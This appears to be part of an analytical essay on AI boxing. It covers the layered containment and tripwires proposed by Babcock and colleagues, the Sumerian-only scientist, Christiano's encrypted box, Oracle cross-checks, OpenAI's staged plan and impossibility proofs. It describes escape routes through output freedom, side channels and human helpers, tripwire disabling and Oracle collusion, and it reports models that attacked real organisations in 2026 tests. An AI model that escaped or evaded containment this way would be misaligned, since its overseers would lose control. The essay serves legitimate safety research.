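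Other critics object to expecting so much from one act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but argues that many people and institutions could bring it about together. Its example is an "AI immune system" for the internet. A commenter in *pivotal acts means something specific* thinks the concept of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenges readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

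Yudkowsky's cards already allow for a lower standard. If raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% is highly desirable, a boxed system that did so would be very valuable. Bob's argument shows only that a provability oracle would probably not end the danger, so the oracle might still be useful. The narrow definition still guards against treating every small benefit as a reason to build a powerful and risky system. Anyone who proposes a box under the lower standard has to estimate how much it would help and compare that with the risk of building the system inside it.

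*The AGI Containment Problem* requires even less of a box's output, because the box is mainly meant to let researchers test a system and trust the results. The paper sorts precautions by how much they burden the developers. A light precaution takes about as much effort as using a software library, a medium one noticeably slows the system or its development, and a heavy one severely limits what people can do with the system. Limiting the system to a few multiple-choice questions is effective but heavy, because it makes the system much less useful and harder to study.

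The paper therefore recommends several overlapping layers of protection, with monitors that raise an alarm when one is breached. If three layers each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a capable system could look for a weakness that the layers share, so their failures would probably not be independent. The alarms may let people shut the system down before it breaches the remaining layers.

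This use of a box does not require a pivotal theorem, but the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test might themselves be unsafe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during security tests in 2026, so test environments are not yet reliably contained.

Testing can still be worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the cryptographic weaknesses while testing their models' abilities before release, and defenders now have some time to prepare. Yudkowsky could reply that the two companies made the discovery separately, which supports his view that dangerous abilities soon spread beyond the first group to have them. Containing a test well at one company does not contain other companies' models.

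## What common box proposals leave out

People new to AI boxing often try to design a better box, and they tend to arrive at the same few designs. Bloom and Multicore list dozens of forum posts on the subject, including proposals from 2010, 2020, 2022 and 2023 to keep an AI in a simulated world. Most of these designs would provide some protection, but they usually depend on an unstated assumption about the system's task.

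### A sealed machine far away

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice proposes a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon before she arrives at her theorem prover. It has no robot arms, and its only connection to Earth is a radio link that carries its answers. She reasons that even if it turned against people, it would be stuck on the Moon without hands.

The chamber would stop employees from plugging in a network cable or carrying the machine home, and it would keep the system from touching anything outside. Bob replies that people aren't clever enough to foresee everything a much smarter system might try, and he raises the possibility of side channels. But the chamber would have a problem even without side channels, because the radio link is there to carry answers. If a 500-word report has 50 bits of output freedom, sending it from the Moon delays it by 1.3 seconds but leaves all 50 bits.

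Alice assumes that a system without hands can't do much. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person. If that person wants its help to build technology that no human could have invented, she will have to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, acting as its arms and legs. Following its instructions is her job, so the AI doesn't need to be persuasive.

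This objection applies to instructions that nobody can check. A prover that sends back only one bit about a theorem chosen beforehand gives no instructions, so it could run on the Moon. A locked room on Earth would also work, and repairs would be easier there.

### Simulated worlds and hidden facts

Alice next puts the system inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the layers or the hardware. When Bob says the system could still manipulate people, she proposes not telling it about people either. Bob answers that it may deduce a lot by looking at its own code.

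Extra layers of simulation help contain a system that breaks out of one, because it ends up in another and its keepers may notice. But the layers don't stop a misleading answer, because the keepers deliberately pass each answer out through all of them.

Both ideas assume that the system can do its job without the hidden facts. This is true of some jobs. For example, a system that knows only an invented world can still prove theorems about prime numbers. But the questions people most want to ask are often the ones that reveal the most. To say which flood barrier a real city should build, the system needs its keepers to describe the city, and that description, like the measurements of the staircase, will reveal something about people.

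A system that believes its world is simulated isn't necessarily safer, either. In the 2026 security tests, Claude models that had reached the real internet kept writing that it was simulated, and continued their attacks.

It still makes sense to withhold facts that the task doesn't require, above all facts about the safeguards. Babcock and colleagues suggest barriers inside the box that would stop an AI from disabling its tripwires, which are alarms that shut it down if it behaves dangerously. The same barriers could keep it from learning which tripwires exist. The system doesn't need to know that to answer questions about flood barriers, but its keepers shouldn't rely on it never working it out.

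### A scientist that reads only Sumerian

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, a forum post from January 2024, proposes a more elaborate way to keep an AI ignorant. Developers would train an AI scientist only on scientific texts translated into Sumerian, which the post describes as extinct for 4,000 years. A second, less capable AI, the reporter, would translate the scientist's output into English only if it was about medical research. People would interact with the scientist only through the reporter.

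To manipulate anyone, the scientist would first have to trick the reporter. If the scientist got out, it would have trouble talking to people online, and it might leave traces. Probably fewer than a thousand people understand Sumerian fluently, and the language is unrelated to any living one, so an unexplained Sumerian passage online would look suspicious.

The post presents this as one layer of protection among several, for AI at about human level, not superintelligence. It is "not actually vouching for this exact solution", which was proposed after about two hours of research on Sumerian.

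One commenter thought that Welsh would provide most of the benefit with less effort. The authors replied that Welsh speakers have online forums, which an escaped AI could use as a way in, but conceded that such an AI might find a translator first. They also agreed that using Sumerian would make the scientist's reasoning harder for people to follow, which is a serious loss if reading it is one of the main ways to catch misbehavior. Another commenter pointed out that a model with superhuman skill at physics would be very dangerous even if it never learned a human language.

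A commenter who liked the proposal raised the objection that matters most for the choice of task. The scientist might give instructions for medical research with side effects that serve its own goals. The reporter would pass them, because it checks what an answer is about, not the effects of following it. If the scientist recommends which of 1,000 compounds to test first, and nobody can tell which is best, it has about 10 bits of freedom in its output, whether it writes in Sumerian or English.

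The reporter may be the most useful part of the design. If people could trust it and it restated every answer in its own words, it would remove many of the scientist's choices of wording, though not its choice of compound. The post also sensibly points out that developers control the training and can avoid giving a system abilities its job doesn't need.

### Running the system in encrypted form

Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) deals with side channels as a class, so nobody has to find them one by one. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read.

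Suppose you want a stranger to add 3 to your secret number, 5. You add a random key, say 7, and send the stranger 12. The stranger adds 3 and sends back 15. You subtract 7 and get 8, and the stranger has done the sum without learning your number or the result. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the stranger run any program this way. Craig Gentry had recently shown that it was possible, provided a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it seems.

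In Christiano's plan, the program is a dangerous AI called Hal.

1. The keepers run Hal in encrypted form, well away from the secret key. An observer can't distinguish this from an encrypted run of a harmless program, so Hal's activity has no effect that any practical computation could detect.
2. Hal writes the code of a new AI, also in encrypted form, and the keepers destroy Hal.
3. A test, still under encryption, checks whether the new AI is "certifiably friendly", meaning that a program can verify its good behaviour. The keepers decrypt only the one-bit result.
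4. If the new AI passes, they run it and decrypt its output. If it fails, they do nothing.

Christiano is more explicit about the task than most people who propose boxes. He writes that "What to do with a boxed AI is another question", and warns that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give them.

Yudkowsky objected that people were very unlikely to be able to verify a friendly AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers, and checking a finished AI from an enemy would take much stronger proofs. Christiano replied that Hal could write the proof, so people would need only a formal language for stating what "friendly" means, though he admitted this might be just as hard. He told another critic that the weak point was the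 friendliness test, not the quarantine.

The discussion also shows how easily a task can grow. One participant doubted that automatic checking was feasible and suggested that the AI write a textbook on building a friendly AI, with exercises. The encryption would be the same, but the keepers would read a book instead of one bit. If a 100,000-word textbook had one equally good substitute for every tenth word, those choices alone would let the AI send 10,000 bits. Christiano said he would be very afraid of giving it such a powerful channel.

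Computing power is a further problem. *FHE can't save us*, a post that accepts the idea in theory, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption multiplies the computation a task requires by 1,000 to 1,000,000. A day's work would then take about 3 to 2,700 years on the same computer. Even with several hardware breakthroughs, the post expects the task to require 10 to 100 times the usual computation. It also warns that whoever held the keys would have the dangerous power to decide when to release a superintelligence.

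*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes secure multi-party computation, a method that needs less computation. The owner of a program splits it into shares that look random and gives them to at least three helpers, who process them together without learning what the program is. Security depends on the helpers following the rules and not pooling their shares, but not on an unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. In a demonstration with a simple simulated world, vastly smaller than a frontier AI model, the protected version took about three times as long as the ordinary one.

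Avoiding the assumption may prove important, because AI has become good at breaking codes. The cryptographer Matthew Green suggested, in a passage posted by Willison (2026), that AI attacks could increase confidence in the hard problems that survive them, unless AI undermines all of them. A keeper who relies on homomorphic encryption is assuming that at least one suitable problem will survive.

Either method could be a serious defence against side channels if it became practical. But somebody eventually decrypts the result and uses it, and the encryption doesn't restrict what the result can be.

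### Comparing several Oracles

Another common suggestion is to ask several Oracles the same question and trust the answer only if they agree. This catches accidental mistakes. If two Oracles are each wrong about 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one question in 400. But if similar training makes one wrong in 80% of the cases where the other is, both will be wrong on one question in 25. Spiro found a high correlation between the errors of leading models, which suggests that the second case is more realistic.

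The comparison also needs a question with only one right answer. Two honest Oracles should agree on whether a bolt will hold ten tonnes, but if an engineer asks each for a bridge design, she will get two different ones. She can't treat the difference as a sign of dishonesty, so she has to choose between the designs, which gives each Oracle a reason to make its own look better.

Hostile Oracles might also cooperate, perhaps without exchanging messages. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers multiple AIs "harder to make safe, not easier". This claim is too strong as a general rule, since a second Oracle that only checks the first one's arithmetic seems unlikely to reduce safety. The claim is more plausible when every Oracle can influence what people do next.

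### Questions for any proposal

People who propose these boxes concentrate on the barriers and say little about what the system will do, who will use its answers and how often. Christiano is an exception. He raises the question but leaves most of it open. Even Babcock and colleagues, who divide containment into seven subproblems so as to leave no blind spots, omit the choice of task. Their list includes human factors, alarms and what happens when one layer fails, and they credit Yampolskiy's earlier work with the idea of "safe questions". Their box is mainly for testing, which may be why the omission troubled them less.

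The number of questions is especially easy to forget. One of Fischer's commenters worried about 8,000 or so yes-or-no choices. That figure is only a guess at what would be dangerous, but an office that asked 20 unchecked yes-or-no questions a day would reach it in 400 days without anyone deciding to give the system more freedom.

Anyone who proposes a box should therefore be able to answer these questions:

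1. What will people ask the system, and who chooses the questions?
2. How many different outputs would they accept, counting silence and any wrong answers they couldn't catch?
3. How will they check an answer before anyone acts on it?
4. Who will read the answers, who will act on them, and who can order a release?
5. How many questions will they ask in total, and what will stop them from asking more?
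6. Could anything outside the box help the system do its task or earn its reward?
7. What would the answers be worth if the system were as hostile as the box assumes?

Alice's chamber on the Moon doesn't settle any of these questions. Her provability oracle does much better on the first three, and Bob answers the seventh when he complains that the oracle is useless.

The designer shouldn't be the only person who judges the answers. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's Law, a saying in computer security that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break". They conclude that only time and careful review by many independent experts can produce good security.

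### Whether developers would use a box

All of these proposals assume that developers would want to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers won't. They recall that sceptics used to say nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. But companies now connect AI to the internet, let it run code, and give it access to people's email and calendars, because it earns more money that way. They argue that if one company kept its AI tightly confined, a more reckless one would gain control of the future.

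Cost may discourage developers from using a box. *FHE can't save us* doubts that any company would voluntarily multiply its training costs by ten, and a reader of the Sumerian post asked how far a medical start-up that used the method would fall behind its competitors. Developers who do adopt a box may later weaken it. Babcock and colleagues worry that a container might be usable only up to a point, and that a researcher might then break something essential to get round a limitation.

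On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. They use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that AIs don't get internet access while training, so they had assumed the industry was more cautious than it was.

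OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes the decision part of a three-stage plan. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Real work by staff, with access to the internet, Slack messages and source code | The model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
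| Public release | Anything customers ask for, within the rules | The model's alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI boxes its models during the research stage. Its strongest models continually test the isolation, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company said in August that its stricter research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So a leading developer will accept such costs and delays for a box, at least after its models have attacked another company.

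But OpenAI intends to take each successful model out of the box. The document calls the move to internal use a major change in risk, and a model has to pass a safety review first. It also says developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, yet alignment is one of the main protections during internal use. The review has to justify the greater reliance on alignment, so it should not pass a model that behaved well only because it was in a box.

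The work inside the box also goes well beyond answering questions. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem. "They won't" is therefore wrong about training, where at least one company now does what Yudkowsky and Soares thought quaint. Most newcomers, though, imagine a box that holds a powerful system permanently and lets it do only one narrow job. "They won't" is still right about that kind of box, which OpenAI's plan doesn't include.

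Competition might be less of an obstacle if every company had to follow the same rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers of frontier models to secure the systems they control. Such a law could make better containment common, but it wouldn't by itself restrict what people ask the systems to do.

### What the impossibility proof covers

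Some people make the opposite mistake of believing that boxing can't work at all, a view that predates any proof. Babcock and colleagues quote the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the writer Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. This requires a test that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people, and they prove mathematically that no such test exists.

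The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program T, one can build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

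This proof is valid, but it only rules out a test that works for every program. People can still be sure about some particular programs. For example, one that prints the number 4 and stops is plainly harmless. Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, grants that people can completely verify a program that only plays noughts and crosses.

The paper's comparison with "busy beavers" illustrates the difference. Among all programs of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. No general method can identify busy beavers, but some individual cases can be settled. In 2016 there were about 40 tiny programs of one size that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case of that size.

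Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input. But a machine with that ability can still be limited from outside. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and if somebody cuts its power after an hour, whatever program is running will stop.

Their definition of containment also excludes most of the boxes in this subject. It requires a strategy to let the machine act whenever no harm would result, so a strategy that blocks some harmless actions as a precaution doesn't qualify. A provability oracle blocks nearly everything. Its keepers don't have to predict what the prover will do, because it can only output a 0 or a 1, and they can consider both results before they switch it on. They still need to know that the box will hold and that neither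 result would lead people to do something disastrous. Those questions are hard, but Turing's result doesn't make them unanswerable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but say this can't help with superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a flexible programming language, powerful sensors and information about the state of the whole world. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Their argument, much like Yudkowsky's safe-but-useless tradeoff, is about what a restricted system would be good for.

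In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a more constructive lesson from the same mathematics. They agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but point out that people can build provably aligned systems from parts already proved to be aligned. They also propose requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Their approach still depends on a formal definition of what people value, and proving that such systems exist doesn't show that any of them would be useful.

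Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky said all his own uses had been of the second kind. The case against getting useful work out of a boxed superintelligence also rests mostly on not seeing a way to do it, and a proposal that specified its task well enough could still answer that case.
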